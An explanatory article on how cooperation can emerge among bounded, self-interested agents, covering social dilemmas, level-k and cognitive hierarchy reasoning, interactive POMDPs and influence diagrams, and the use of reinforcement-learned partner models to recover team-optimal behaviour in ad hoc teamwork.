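# How cooperation can emerge among bounded, self-interested agents

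## What does it mean for self-interest to defeat teamwork?

In game theory and the study of multi-agent systems, cooperation means acting so that everyone involved does better than they would by acting at cross purposes. Self-interest does not guarantee cooperation, because agents that each choose what is best for themselves, given what they expect of the others, can reach an outcome that all of them like less than another they could have reached. Standard game theory describes this problem for players who reason perfectly and know that the others do too. Real agents, whether people, firms or computer programs, look only a few steps ahead, remember only part of what has happened and learn from few encounters. Some limits can make cooperation easier, but Chandrasekaran, Doshi and colleagues (2017) showed in *Can bounded and self-interested agents be teammates?* that a limit on how deeply agents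 reason about each other can prevent a team from achieving its best result.

A self-interested agent, as the term is used here, ranks outcomes by its own preferences and acts on that ranking. It need not be selfish, because its preferences can be about anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a group whose members rationally pursue any goals may all have less success than if they had not done so. This can happen to two charities with different causes as easily as to two thieves.

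### Games, policies and best responses

A game, in the technical sense, consists of a set of agents, a set of actions for each agent, and a payoff function for each agent that assigns a number to every combination of actions. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) uses this definition for a single encounter in which all agents act at once. With two agents, the game fits in a small table, and each agent is called the other's partner, whether or not their interests agree.

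A policy is a rule for how an agent acts after each history of observations. In a one-off encounter there is no history, so a policy is just an action, or a probability for each action if the agent randomises. In a repeated game, a policy can depend on earlier rounds, as in "do whatever the partner did last time".

An agent seldom knows what its partner will do, so it needs a way to score an action that may turn out well or badly. The usual one is expected utility, in which the agent multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds up:

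V = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The x's are the possible results, the p's are their probabilities, and u(x) is the value the agent puts on result x. For someone who values every euro equally, an even chance of losing 10 euros or winning 20 is worth 5 euros.

A best response is the policy that gives an agent the highest expected payoff, given what it believes its partner will do. Textbooks usually assume the agent knows its partner's policy. A bounded agent has only its belief, so even a correctly computed best response can be a poor choice if that belief is wrong.

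When each agent's policy is a best response to what the other actually does, the two policies form a Nash equilibrium, and neither agent can gain by changing its policy alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if agents may randomise. An equilibrium need not be good for anybody, so economists use a separate standard to compare outcomes. One outcome Pareto-dominates another if at least one agent is better off in it and nobody is worse off, and an outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome dominates it. Self-interest defeats teamwork when agents reach a Nash equilibrium that is not Pareto-optimal.

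### A failure of expectations

In the matching game, two agents each choose A or B without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff and the second is the partner's.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent plays B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a common-interest game, meaning both players rank the outcomes the same way. Yet (A, A) and (B, B) are both Nash equilibria. If both play B, an agent that switches to A alone drops from 1 to 0, so neither switches. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) uses the same table to show that two learners can converge on the worse equilibrium even when each does nearly as well as any fixed action would have done against its partner's actual play.

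Suppose an agent believes its partner will play A with probability p. Playing A is then worth 2p and playing B is worth 1 − p, so A is better when p is above one third and B is better when p is below it. At exactly one third the agent is indifferent, and if both agents randomise, playing A with that probability, they are in another equilibrium, worth only ⅔ to each.

It seems obvious that rational players would both choose A. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018), which calls the game Hi-Lo, reports that virtually everyone in experiments picks the better option. But it is hard to explain why this is rational. An agent has reason to play A only if it expects its partner to play A, and the partner has reason to play A only if it expects the same of the agent. This reasoning is circular, so it gives neither of them a reason to choose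 A. Gold and Colman reject the argument that a player should assume even odds about its partner, which would make A worth 1 and B worth ½. A partner who can follow that argument will play A for certain, which contradicts the assumption of even odds.

Their objection applies to players who reason without limit. An agent that assumes its partner is equally likely to choose either action, and reasons no further, plays A. A partner who reasons the same way also plays A, and each gets 2. For bounded agents, the danger in the matching game is anything that pushes p below one third, such as a run of bad experiences, a convention from another population, or a crude model of the partner.

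In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an old language model, on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The two models failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. The researchers designed the experiment to create this conflict, so the figures don't estimate how often it would happen in traffic, but they do show that two agents with the same goal can block an ambulance when each follows a sensible but different rule.

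### A failure of incentives

Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one. Each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2, and must decide whether to give their cap away or keep it without seeing the other's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses this example to show that ordinary exchange has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, the game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation tried out on two colleagues in 1950. Giving is cooperating (C) and keeping is defecting (D).

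| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent plays D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose gives, Bill gets 3 by keeping and 2 by giving. If Rose keeps, he gets 1 by keeping and 0 by giving. Keeping, or defecting, is therefore his best response whatever Rose does, and the same is true for her. This makes (D, D) the only equilibrium, although both players would get 2 instead of 1 if they cooperated by giving. Taking turns exploiting each other would average only 1.5 each. A game is a social dilemma if each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate.

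The same calculation as before shows how this game differs from the matching game. If the agent believes that its partner will cooperate with probability q, its expected payoff is 2q from cooperating and 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q, from defecting. Defecting is better by exactly 1 whatever q is, so the agent needs to know only its own payoffs to see that it should defect.

So the remedies have to differ. A pair stuck on B will move to A and stay there if each agent's estimate of p rises above one third, and communication can raise it. Hammond and colleagues observe that when agents have identical preferences, one can announce its action and the rest can follow, since the leader has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that fully believes its partner's promise to cooperate still does best by defecting, so the incentive has to change,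 for example by repeating the game so that defecting now lowers an agent's later payoffs. Giving each agent the sum of both payoffs would also make cooperation the best choice in the dilemma, but in the matching game it would only double every payoff and leave both equilibria in place.

Hammond and colleagues similarly divide failures of cooperation into miscoordination among agents with the same goal and conflict among agents with different goals. They expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. They warn that conflict may get worse as agents become more capable, because they will also be better at pursuing their own goals against those of others.

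The stag hunt does not fit neatly into either of the two tables. Two hunters get 9 each if both hunt the stag. One who hunts a hare gets 8 if the other hunts the stag and 7 if both hunt hares, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. Gold and Colman count this as a common-interest game because one outcome is best for both, but the players do not rank all the outcomes alike, so it is not one on the stricter definition. If the hunters fail to cooperate, the cause is still what they expect of each other. Hunting the stag is the best response only for a hunter who is more than seven-eighths sure that the other will do the same, a much higher threshold than one third. Talking may not make them that confident. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that a promise to hunt the stag carries no information, because each hunter wants the other to hunt it whatever they themselves intend to do.

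### Three kinds of bound

The economist Herbert Simon coined the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he wanted to replace "economic man", who calculates everything, with an agent whose choices fit the information and computing power that organisms actually have. Three such limits matter in games with a partner, and they work differently.

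One bound is how deeply an agent reasons about others. To predict its partner, an agent has to predict what the partner predicts about the agent, and so on without end. A level-k agent stops this regress at a fixed depth. The level-0 model is of a partner that does not reason about other agents. A level-1 agent best-responds to that partner, a level-2 agent can best-respond to a level-1 partner, and so on. Extra levels need not help. If the level-0 partner in the matching game plays B, the level-1 agent plays B, and so does every higher-level agent. Chandrasekaran, Doshi and colleagues (2014), in *Team Behavior in Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams with Applications to Ad Hoc Teams*, found the same pattern in a small grid where two agents could have met for a larger reward.

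Memory and computation set a separate limit. Take an agent that sees one of two signals at each step and chooses between two actions. Over five steps it can face 31 different histories of signals, counting the empty one at the start, and a policy must specify an action for each. By the counting rule in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024), that makes 2³¹ policies, about two billion. Two such agents have over four billion billion pairs of policies, which makes brute-force search impractical. The statistician Leonard Savage described the underlying difficulty in a simpler case. By the standard theory, someone who must bet on a remote digit of π should compute it, even if the computing costs more than the prize.

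Limited reasoning is not always a handicap. Two colleagues of Flood and Dresher played the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row. The equilibrium required both to defect every time, but they did not. Commenting on a draft report of the experiment, Nash attributed this partly to people's inability to reason backwards through a hundred moves.

The remaining bound is experience. An agent may have all the computing power it needs and still have met its partner only twice, or never. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) named the extreme case ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent must work with unfamiliar teammates and cannot agree on a strategy with them beforehand. More thinking cannot replace the missing evidence. For example, if half of all possible partners drive on the left, an agent cannot deduce which side its next partner drives on.

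### Learning, and seeing only part of the world

Many of the agents in this field do not reason their way to a policy. They find one by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. In Q-learning, a widely used method, the agent keeps a running estimate Q(s, a) of how good action a is in situation s. After each step it receives a reward r, finds itself in a new situation s′, and corrects the estimate:

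Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the surprise, the gap between what the agent got (plus the best it now expects, discounted by γ) and what it had estimated. The learning rate α sets how far one surprise moves the estimate. Suppose this agent plays the matching game with a partner that always plays B. The game has no later situation, so only r counts. With α at 0.1 and estimates starting at zero, the value of B climbs to 0.1, then 0.19, and on towards 1, while A stays at zero however often the agent tries it. The agent correctly learns that B pays better with this partner, but it will never see the payoff of 2 unless both agents happen to try A in the same round.

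Partial observability makes cooperation harder. In card games, traffic and most robot tasks, each agent sees only part of the world's state, and different agents see different parts. An agent then has to act on its history of observations, because the latest one may leave out something important that it saw earlier. Amato notes that policies that react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history. An agent also cannot see what its partner observes, so two agents with identical payoffs and ways of thinking can still fail to coordinate because one saw a signal that the other missed.

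### Built in, or emergent

There are two easy ways to build teamwork into machines. A designer can give all the agents a single shared reward, which is what makes a learning problem cooperative, according to Amato. Or a planner can work out the best joint policy centrally and give each agent its part. Chandrasekaran and colleagues write that the established team planning methods work this way and also assume that the agents start with common beliefs. Both approaches are useful when one party owns all the agents, but they leave open what happens when agents from different makers meet.

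Cooperation emerges when agents reach a better joint outcome while each still chooses its policy based on its own payoffs and beliefs, and nobody gives them a joint plan or changes their payoffs. It has to be more than luck, since two agents tossing coins will reach (A, A) a quarter of the time. In the matching game, the test is whether agents without a prior agreement come to expect each other to play A. The prisoner's dilemma is a harder test. No best-responding agent cooperates in a single round between agents whose choices are independent, so anyone who reports that cooperation emerged there must identify what was different: future payoffs to protect, a partner whose learning the agent could influence, or some link between the two agents' choices.

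Emergent cooperation is not always clearly separate from cooperation that is built in. Chandrasekaran and colleagues fix their level-k agents by adding learned policies to the partner models at the bottom of the hierarchy, and they train those policies on the whole team's reward. No planner gives the agents a joint plan, but some of the teamwork comes from training on that shared reward.

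## Why can agents that reason a few steps ahead miss the best joint plan?

Without learned policies, level-k agents can settle on a worse joint plan than the best one available, however many levels they use. Chandrasekaran and colleagues turned to learned policies for this reason. Their agents plan in a framework that tracks both the world and what the partner may be thinking, and the failure comes from how this framework stops the partner's thinking from going on forever.

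### Planning with a model of the partner

The framework extends the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of a single agent that sees only part of the world. The agent holds a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. It revises this belief by Bayes' rule after every action and observation, and it picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. In the tiger game, a common test problem, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. The agent gains 10 points for finding the prize and loses 100 for meeting the tiger. It can also listen for a growl, which loses 1 point and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. An agent that starts with no information is 85% sure where the tiger is after one growl. Opening the other door would then earn an average of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points, so the agent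 should listen again. After two growls from the same side, it is about 97% sure, and opening the other door would earn about 6.7 points on average.

Now suppose a second agent faces the same doors, and the tiger moves to a random door whenever anyone opens one. Earlier growls then no longer indicate where the tiger is, so each agent needs to predict what the other will do. An ordinary POMDP can model the partner only as noise, such as a fixed 10% chance per turn that a given door opens. An agent that plans this way cannot learn that its partner is patient, or work out that the partner has probably heard the same two growls and is about to open a door.

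Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, removed this limitation with the interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP. Agent i now has beliefs about interactive states, each of which combines a state of the world with a model of the partner j:

ISᵢ = S × Mⱼ

Here S is the set of world states and Mⱼ is the model space, the set of partner models that i considers. One interactive state in the tiger game could be "the tiger is on the left, and j is 70% sure that it is". Some models are simple rules, such as the no-information model, which gives each of j's actions the same probability. Intentional models are richer because they give j beliefs and preferences and assume that j acts on them rationally.

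Revising a belief takes more steps than before. For each interactive state, i uses the model of j to predict j's action and works out how the two actions together change the world. It then considers what j may have observed and how that would change j's belief. Finally, i moves probability towards the interactive states that best fit its own observation. Because i cannot see or directly alter j's model, it can influence what j thinks only by changing what j observes. *AutoToM* (2025) applies this construction to questions about what one person thinks another believes.

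### Where the nesting stops

Intentional models bring back the endless regress of predictions about predictions, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi avoid by building beliefs from the bottom up. A level-0 belief covers only the world, with the partner's actions treated as noise. A level-1 belief covers the world and the partner's level-0 models, and each further level adds one more layer:

IS₀ = S, IS₁ = S × M₀, …, ISₗ = S × Mₗ₋₁

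The nesting stops at level 0 partly because no computer can exactly solve the infinite version in general. Even the finite version takes a lot of computation. With ten models at each level, a level-3 agent has to solve on the order of a thousand POMDPs. An agent with unlimited foresight would also have to predict a partner that is predicting it, and this self-reference leads to a logical impossibility much like Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi acknowledge that an agent that models partners only up to a certain level can fail to predict a partner that reasons more deeply. Chen, Doshi and Zeng, in *Iterative Online Planning in Multiagent Settings*, warn more generally that an arbitrary limit on the model space may exclude the partner's true model.

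Chandrasekaran and colleagues use the interactive dynamic influence diagram (I-DID), a graphical form of the I-POMDP. Its nodes stand for chance events, decisions and payoffs, its arrows show what depends on what, and the pattern repeats for each time step. A model node contains the candidate models of the partner. A program solves the diagram from the lowest level up. It finds the best policy for each level-0 model, uses those policies as predictions in the level-1 diagram, solves that diagram, and continues upwards. The number of candidate models grows quickly because each one can branch with every action and observation. With five actions and three observations, 100 models can become 1,500 after one step. The program limits this growth by merging models that predict the same behaviour, since j's thoughts affect i only through j's actions.

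### The grid meeting problem

*Team Behavior in Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (Chandrasekaran, Doshi and colleagues, 2014) demonstrated the failure on a nine-cell grid. Agent i starts in the middle of the top row and agent j in the middle of the right-hand column.

| Left column | Middle column | Right column |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 (agent i) | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 (agent j) |
| 1 | 1 | 15 |

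Each agent can move one cell in any direction or stay where it is, and it collects the number in the cell where it ends up. If both end up in the same cell, they receive twice the sum of their two rewards. For a single move, only two choices per agent are worth considering. Agent i can go left for 15 or right for 10, and agent j can go down for 15 or up for 10. Right and up both lead to the top right corner, where a meeting pays 2 × (10 + 10) = 40. The team totals are:

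| | j moves up | j moves down |
|---|---|---|
| **i moves left** | 25 | 30 |
| **i moves right** | 40 | 25 |

If both agents care about the team total, this is a common-interest game with two equilibria, much like the matching game. Meeting in the corner is best. But if i is going left and j is going down, the total falls from 30 to 25 if only one of them changes its move.

At level 0, agent i ignores j and goes left, because 15 is the largest number it can reach. Agent j goes down for the same reason. A level-1 agent i predicts that j will go down, compares 30 for left with 25 for right, and goes left. A level-1 agent j predicts that i will go left, and goes down. At level 2, agent i models j as a level-1 agent instead of a level-0 one, but it still predicts that j will go down, so it still goes left.

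If agents at some level go left and down, agents one level higher predict that, face the same choice between 30 and 25, and also go left and down. Since level-0 agents go left and down, agents at every finite level do too, and the team always gets 30 rather than 40.

Both agents' predictions are correct throughout. A level-2 agent i expects j to go down, and j does. Agent i may be wrong about j's level, but watching j's moves would never reveal the mistake, because agents of every level act alike in the grid. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that an observer can infer an agent's level from its action only if agents of different levels choose different actions. It also describes a negotiation game in which a level-0 and a level-2 player make identical proposals.

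In their Observation 1, Chandrasekaran and colleagues state that in some cooperative settings, rational agents with finitely nested models may not choose the best joint behaviour. A single example is enough to prove this, and the grid is one. They conclude that finite nesting cannot be relied on to produce teamwork, though they point out that the level-0 solution may happen to coincide with what a good teammate would do. The example does not show how common such settings are.

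They explain that a cooperative move often benefits an agent only if its partner makes a supporting move, which may look unattractive by itself. If j goes up alone, it gets 10 instead of 15. A level-0 model of j leaves out i's choice, so it lacks the reason for going up, even if the program solves it perfectly.

### Changing the bottom of the hierarchy

Chandrasekaran and colleagues blame the bounded reasoning of the level-0 agents. One way to check this is to replace the level-0 partner with one that reasons even less. Suppose that it tosses a coin to choose between up and down. If i values the team total, it now expects:

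right: ½ × 40 + ½ × 25 = 32.5

left: ½ × 25 + ½ × 30 = 27.5

So a level-1 agent i goes right. By the same arithmetic, a level-1 agent j goes up, and they meet for 40. Level-2 agents predict this and also go to the corner, and by induction so do agents at every higher level. A coin-tosser does no reasoning at all, so shallow reasoning at level 0 cannot fully explain why agents miss the best plan. The result depends on how likely the level-0 partner is to make the cooperative move. If agent i goes right instead of left, the team gains 15 if j goes up and loses 5 if j does anything else. Agent i should therefore go right whenever it thinks the probability that j goes up is above one quarter. If the hierarchy starts with a reward-seeking partner, that probability is zero, and it stays zero at every higher level.

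Assuming a random partner does not reliably solve the problem, though. The no-information model gives each of agent j's five moves, including staying put, a probability of one fifth. For the move up, this is just below the threshold, so a level-1 agent i goes left and the higher levels do the same.

| Level-0 partner | Chance that it goes to the corner | Choice at level 1 and above | Team total at level 1 and above |
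|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the largest reward in reach | 0 | Separate cells | 30 |
| Picks any of its five moves at random | 1/5 | Separate cells | 30 |
| Picks up or down (left or right for i) at random | 1/2 | The corner | 40 |

The result also depends on what the agents value. Suppose that each cares only about its own reward and that they split the 40 equally when they meet. Going left then gives i 15 whatever j does, while going right gives it 20 if j comes and 10 if not. Now i should go right only if it thinks j is more than 50% likely to come, and it is indifferent if j decides by coin toss. These payoffs make the grid a stag hunt, where going to the corner corresponds to hunting the stag and taking the 15 corresponds to hunting a hare.

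### Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models

Economists use similar hierarchies to describe how people play games. In a strict level-k model, a level-3 player assumes that everyone else is at level 2. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, assume instead that a player who thinks k steps ahead expects a mixture of all the lower steps. This player knows how common the lower steps are relative to each other but ignores anyone who thinks as far ahead or further. Step-0 players choose at random, and the share of players at each step follows a Poisson distribution:

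f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!

The single parameter τ is the average number of steps. At τ = 1.5, about 22% of players are at step 0, 33% at step 1 and 25% at step 2.

The two models can predict different choices. In the "beauty contest" game, players choose numbers from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Random players average 50, so a step-1 player chooses about 33 in either model. A strict level-2 player expects everyone to choose 33 and so chooses 22. With τ at 1.5, a step-2 player in the cognitive hierarchy expects 40% random players and 60% step-1 players. That makes the expected average 40, so the player chooses about 27. Perfect reasoners would all choose zero, but in experiments the group average is usually between 20 and 35.

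In the grid, using a mixture makes no difference. If the lowest agents go for the 15s, so do all the others, and any mixture of them gives the move to the corner a probability of zero. Camerer and colleagues prove more generally that once players at some step choose a pure equilibrium move, players at all higher steps choose it too. The next player up faces a mixture of the group that the previous player faced and players who make the equilibrium move. That move was already a best response to the first group, and it is a best response to the second by definition, so it is also a best response to the mixture.

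Evidence suggests that people don't go many steps up these hierarchies. Camerer and colleagues found that an average of about 1.5 steps fits data from many games. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) asked subjects in a repeated prisoner's dilemma for their strategy for the whole game and their beliefs about other people's strategies. A substantial fraction of them were classified as level 1 or level 2, and higher cognitive ability and more experience predicted higher levels.

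If people reason only a step or two ahead, the assumption about step 0 strongly affects the predictions. Camerer and colleagues describe uniform random choice as a placeholder, but in the stag hunt it determines the predicted outcome. In their version, hunting the stag pays 1 if everyone joins and 0 otherwise, while the safe choice pays x. With one random partner, the stag is the better bet if x is below one half. With two random partners, both join only a quarter of the time, so x has to be below one quarter. When x is 0.4, the model therefore predicts that pairs will mostly hunt the stag and groups of three mostly won't. This fits the experimental finding that larger groups more often end up with the inefficient outcome. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 9, 8, 7 and 0, a random partner makes the stag worth 4.5 on average and the hare 7.5, so everyone from step 1 upwards hunts hares. Random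 choice at step 0 therefore leads to the best joint plan only if that plan is also the better bet against random partners.

People also sometimes reach outcomes that players in these hierarchies cannot. In three of the games that Camerer and colleagues analysed, no number of thinking steps leads to the equilibrium move, yet subjects often chose it. One fix they suggest is to assume that some step-0 players already make that move. If enough of them do, step-1 players will make it too. In the grid, more than a quarter would be enough.

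### When greater depth helps

In games that last for many moves, deeper reasoning can change the outcome. *Game Theory of Mind* (Yoshida, Dolan and Friston, 2008) simulated two hunters who take turns moving along a line of 16 positions. Either hunter alone can catch the rabbit at position 4, but they can catch the stag at position 12 only together. First-order hunters assume that their partner moves without a purpose, second-order hunters assume that their partner is first-order, and so on. Pairs of low-order hunters ended up at the rabbit, and pairs of high-order hunters ended up at the stag.

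Deeper reasoning helps here because the hunters can see each other's positions. A first-order hunter finds the stag attractive when its partner is already near it. A second-order hunter can foresee this and approach the stag from further away, which gives a third-order hunter a reason to set out earlier still. *Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination* (Ferreira, Santos and Pequito, 2021) found this pattern in a similar simulation, where higher-level hunters headed for the stag from more positions. Deeper reasoning doesn't help in the one-move grid with a reward-seeking level 0, because the level-0 partner never goes to the corner and so the next level has no reason to go there.

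Ferreira and colleagues gave their hunters human-like attitudes to risk and found that reasoning beyond level 3 made no difference in the long run. Under the same settings, hunters who maximised ordinary expected utility failed to coordinate. The result also depended on patience. Both hunters preferred hares with a discount factor of 0.85, but went for the stag when it was raised to 0.95.

Yoshida and colleagues also had six people hunt in a maze with two computer partners. A rabbit was worth 10 points to whoever caught it, a stag was worth 20 to each hunter, and hunters lost a point for every move. One program chased rabbits unless both hunters were close to the stag, while the other went after the stag even when a rabbit was nearby. Over 240 rounds, the model that best explained the subjects' moves was one in which they infer how deeply their partner reasons and then reason one step further.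 The subjects could allow for partners reasoning up to an estimated five steps deep, far more than the 1.5 steps of Camerer and colleagues. But the more sophisticated program played at order five, so the subjects had no use for anything higher, and six people is a very small sample. The experiment is better evidence that people adjust to their partner than of how deeply they can reason.

Agents need to adjust how many steps ahead they reason because the best depth depends on the partner. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), language-model agents coordinated best when their depths of reasoning suited each other. Two agents that both reasoned one step ahead could get stuck. When this happened, each expected the other to switch after a failed attempt, so both stayed put and failed again.

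Both stag hunt simulations start from level-0 partners that move at random. Ferreira and colleagues concede that this may be unrealistic for people, and suggest instead using reinforcement learning to train the level-0 policy against copies of itself.

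## How does adding learned policies to the model space restore teamwork?

A level-0 agent cannot work out by planning alone that going to the corner is worthwhile, but it could find out by trying. If agent i happens to go right while j tries going up, j receives the team reward of 40. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore add a level-0 partner model that learns its policy by reinforcement learning. The enlarged framework, which they call the augmented I-DID, keeps the older level-0 models, which plan without learning, so agent i can still predict a partner that heads for the 15.

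Agent i can simulate a partner that learns and treat the resulting policy as one prediction of what the real j might do. The real j does not have to learn anything for this to work.

### What the learning model contains

Like any level-0 model, the new one combines a belief about the world with a frame, which describes the agent's situation:

m′ = ⟨b, θ′⟩

Here b is j's belief about the state of the world at the start. The frame θ′ contains:

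- a learning rate α;
- a seed policy, which is where j's search begins and which includes a fair amount of exploration;
- a description of how actions change the world, what j observes and what the rewards are;
- a candidate policy for agent i.

The simulation needs a policy for i because the rewards depend on what both agents do. If j practised alone, it could not learn the value of a meeting. But j does not know that i exists and experiences i's moves as part of the environment, so it still does no reasoning about other agents and remains at level 0. Because i's policy stays fixed during the simulation, j has an ordinary single-agent learning problem.

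Ceren (2018), in *Optimal Decision-Making in Mixed-Agent Partially Observable Stochastic Environments via Reinforcement Learning*, calls this the single-agent perspective and gives statistical guarantees for learners that use it while other agents are present. Ceren also found that a version in which the learner models the other agent's behaviour needs fewer samples, but a level-0 model is meant to ignore the other agent.

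What j learns depends on which policy the simulation gives to i. In the one-move grid, i can go left, go right, go down, bump into the top wall or stay where it is. Only one of these five choices teaches j to go to the corner:

| Simulated move of i | Team reward if j goes up | Team reward if j goes down | What j learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 25 | Up |
| Left | 25 | 30 | Down |
| Down, into the wall, or none | 11 | 16 | Down |

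### Learning by changing one action at a time

The learning method generalises Monte Carlo Exploring Starts for POMDPs (MCESP). *Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs based on Action Values and Stochastic Optimization* (Perkins, 2002) introduced MCESP for a single agent that cannot see the full state of the world. In such settings, an agent using Q-learning that treats each observation as a state may learn a poor policy or never settle on one, because two situations that look the same may call for different actions.

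MCESP avoids this by comparing neighbouring policies, which choose the same action after every observation except one. The value Q(o, a) is the reward that the agent can expect after first seeing observation o, if it takes action a whenever it sees o and otherwise follows its current policy. What the agent does at o can't affect the reward it earned before first seeing o. So if one action has a higher value than another at o, the whole policy that uses it is better too. Perkins used this to prove that a policy has no better neighbour exactly when it takes the highest-valued action after every observation.

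In Perkins's basic version, the agent reacts only to its latest observation. Chandrasekaran and colleagues let it react to its whole history of observations, written o⃗, over a planning horizon of T steps. They update the value of taking action a after that history as follows:

Q(o⃗, a) ← (1 − α) Q(o⃗, a) + αR

R = Σ γᵗ rₜ, summed from t = t′ to T − 1

The history o⃗ occurs at step t′, rₜ is the team's reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor. R therefore leaves out rewards from before step t′. A history grows with every step, so each one can occur only once in a run, and the agent never has to take the same trial action twice.

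The program then searches for a good policy in five steps:

1. It draws a starting state from j's belief and gives j the seed policy.
2. It runs j's current policy together with i's fixed policy for T steps, recording j's actions and observations and the team's rewards.
3. It updates Q with the reward that followed the history under test.
4. If a different action now has a higher value after that history, it puts that action into j's policy.
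5. It changes j's action after some randomly chosen history and returns to step 2. It can stop once it has rejected several changes.

In the one-move grid, suppose the simulated i always goes right, j's seed policy is to go down, and all values start at zero. With a learning rate of 0.9, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues used in some of their experiments, going down once earns the team 25 and raises the value of "down" to 22.5. Going up once earns 40 and raises the value of "up" to 36, so j switches to going up.

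Longer tasks have far too many policies to test one by one. *Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Teams with PALO Bounds* (Ceren, Doshi and He, 2018) gives formulas for the number of policies and for how the number of neighbours grows. In a three-move version of the grid, with three possible observations and five actions, j can face 13 histories and has 5¹³ policies, or about 1.2 billion. But each policy has only 52 neighbours, since a neighbour differs only in the action j takes after one of the 13 histories, and there are four other actions to choose from. The program can search these neighbours, move to a better policy if there is one, and repeat.

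However, it can get stuck at a local optimum, a policy that no single change improves even though a better policy exists. Perkins tested MCESP in a maze of 11 squares where the agent could see only whether there were openings to its left and right. The agent had 256 possible policies, few enough for Perkins to evaluate every one exactly. Only one was the best overall, and 118 had no chance of ever reaching an exit. For 17 of those 118, no single change produced a policy that could reach one.

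More data does not solve this problem, because an agent can be at a local optimum even if it knows the exact value of every neighbouring policy. More data does make the agent less likely to move to a worse policy by mistake. One version of MCESP guarantees, with a chosen probability, that every change is an improvement and that the search ends at a policy no neighbour beats by more than a chosen margin. In the maze, this version could require nearly two million samples of each neighbouring policy before making a change, even when Perkins set that probability at only 1%. For their ad hoc teamwork tests, Chandrasekaran and colleagues used a faster version without this guarantee and estimated values from 25 runs.

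### Finding partner policies worth simulating

Each learning model needs a policy for i, and in the three-move grid i also has about 1.2 billion policies. Simulating a learner for each one is infeasible, and it would also be wasteful because few of i's policies help with teamwork.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore let the learner practise with its own latest policy. The program gives i a random policy and uses MCESP to find a policy for j that works well with it. It then gives this learned policy to both agents and checks whether j can improve the team's reward by switching to a neighbouring policy. If so, it adds the old and new policies to the candidate predictions of j's behaviour, gives i the new one, and tries again. When j can no longer improve the reward, the program starts over with another random policy for i. For the three-move grid, this procedure reduced i's policies to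 32.

The matching game shows why the program has to start over. If i's random policy is to play B, j learns to play B too. If j alone then switched to A, the team's reward would fall from 2 to 0, so the search stops at the worse equilibrium. It finds the better one only if it restarts with an i that plays A.

Giving j's policy to i also assumes that both agents have the same actions and observations. Even then, i may be a poor partner when it follows j's policy. In the grid, a policy that begins by moving up takes j to the corner but sends i into the top wall. The procedure can still find a good pair of policies, because j may switch to a different policy from the one i copied, but this is not guaranteed.

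A central controller could avoid the copying by searching for a pair of policies directly. Ceren developed a version of MCESP that does this for teams that can communicate instantly. In ad hoc teamwork, however, nobody can control both agents.

Later research on I-DIDs has explored other ways to generate candidate policies. *Diversifying Agent's Behaviors in Interactive Decision Models* (2022) argues that predefined models tend to make the partner's possible behaviours too uniform, and develops methods for generating new ones. *Variational Auto-encoder Based Solutions to Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (2024) does this with a variational auto-encoder, a neural network that learns from examples and can then produce new, similar ones. Both try to prepare an agent for partners whose behaviour nobody has specified beforehand. This aim is broader than finding good teammates, and a wider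 range of behaviours may still not include the cooperative one.

### Keeping the model space small

Once the program has solved or trained the level-0 models, it ranks the resulting policies by expected reward and keeps the best K. Chandrasekaran and colleagues reason that if all the agents' interests agree, the best team behaviour must have the highest expected reward, so this filter should not remove it. They acknowledge that if MCESP has stopped at local optima, the best collaborative policy may not be among the candidates, and then no value of K will include it. They usually choose a fairly large K because they don't know in advance how many good policies there are.

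The ranking also depends on which policy the simulation assigns to i. Going up earns 40 if the simulated i goes right, but only 25 if it goes left. So the filter favours policies that would do well with a suitable partner, whether or not i currently plans to act like one.

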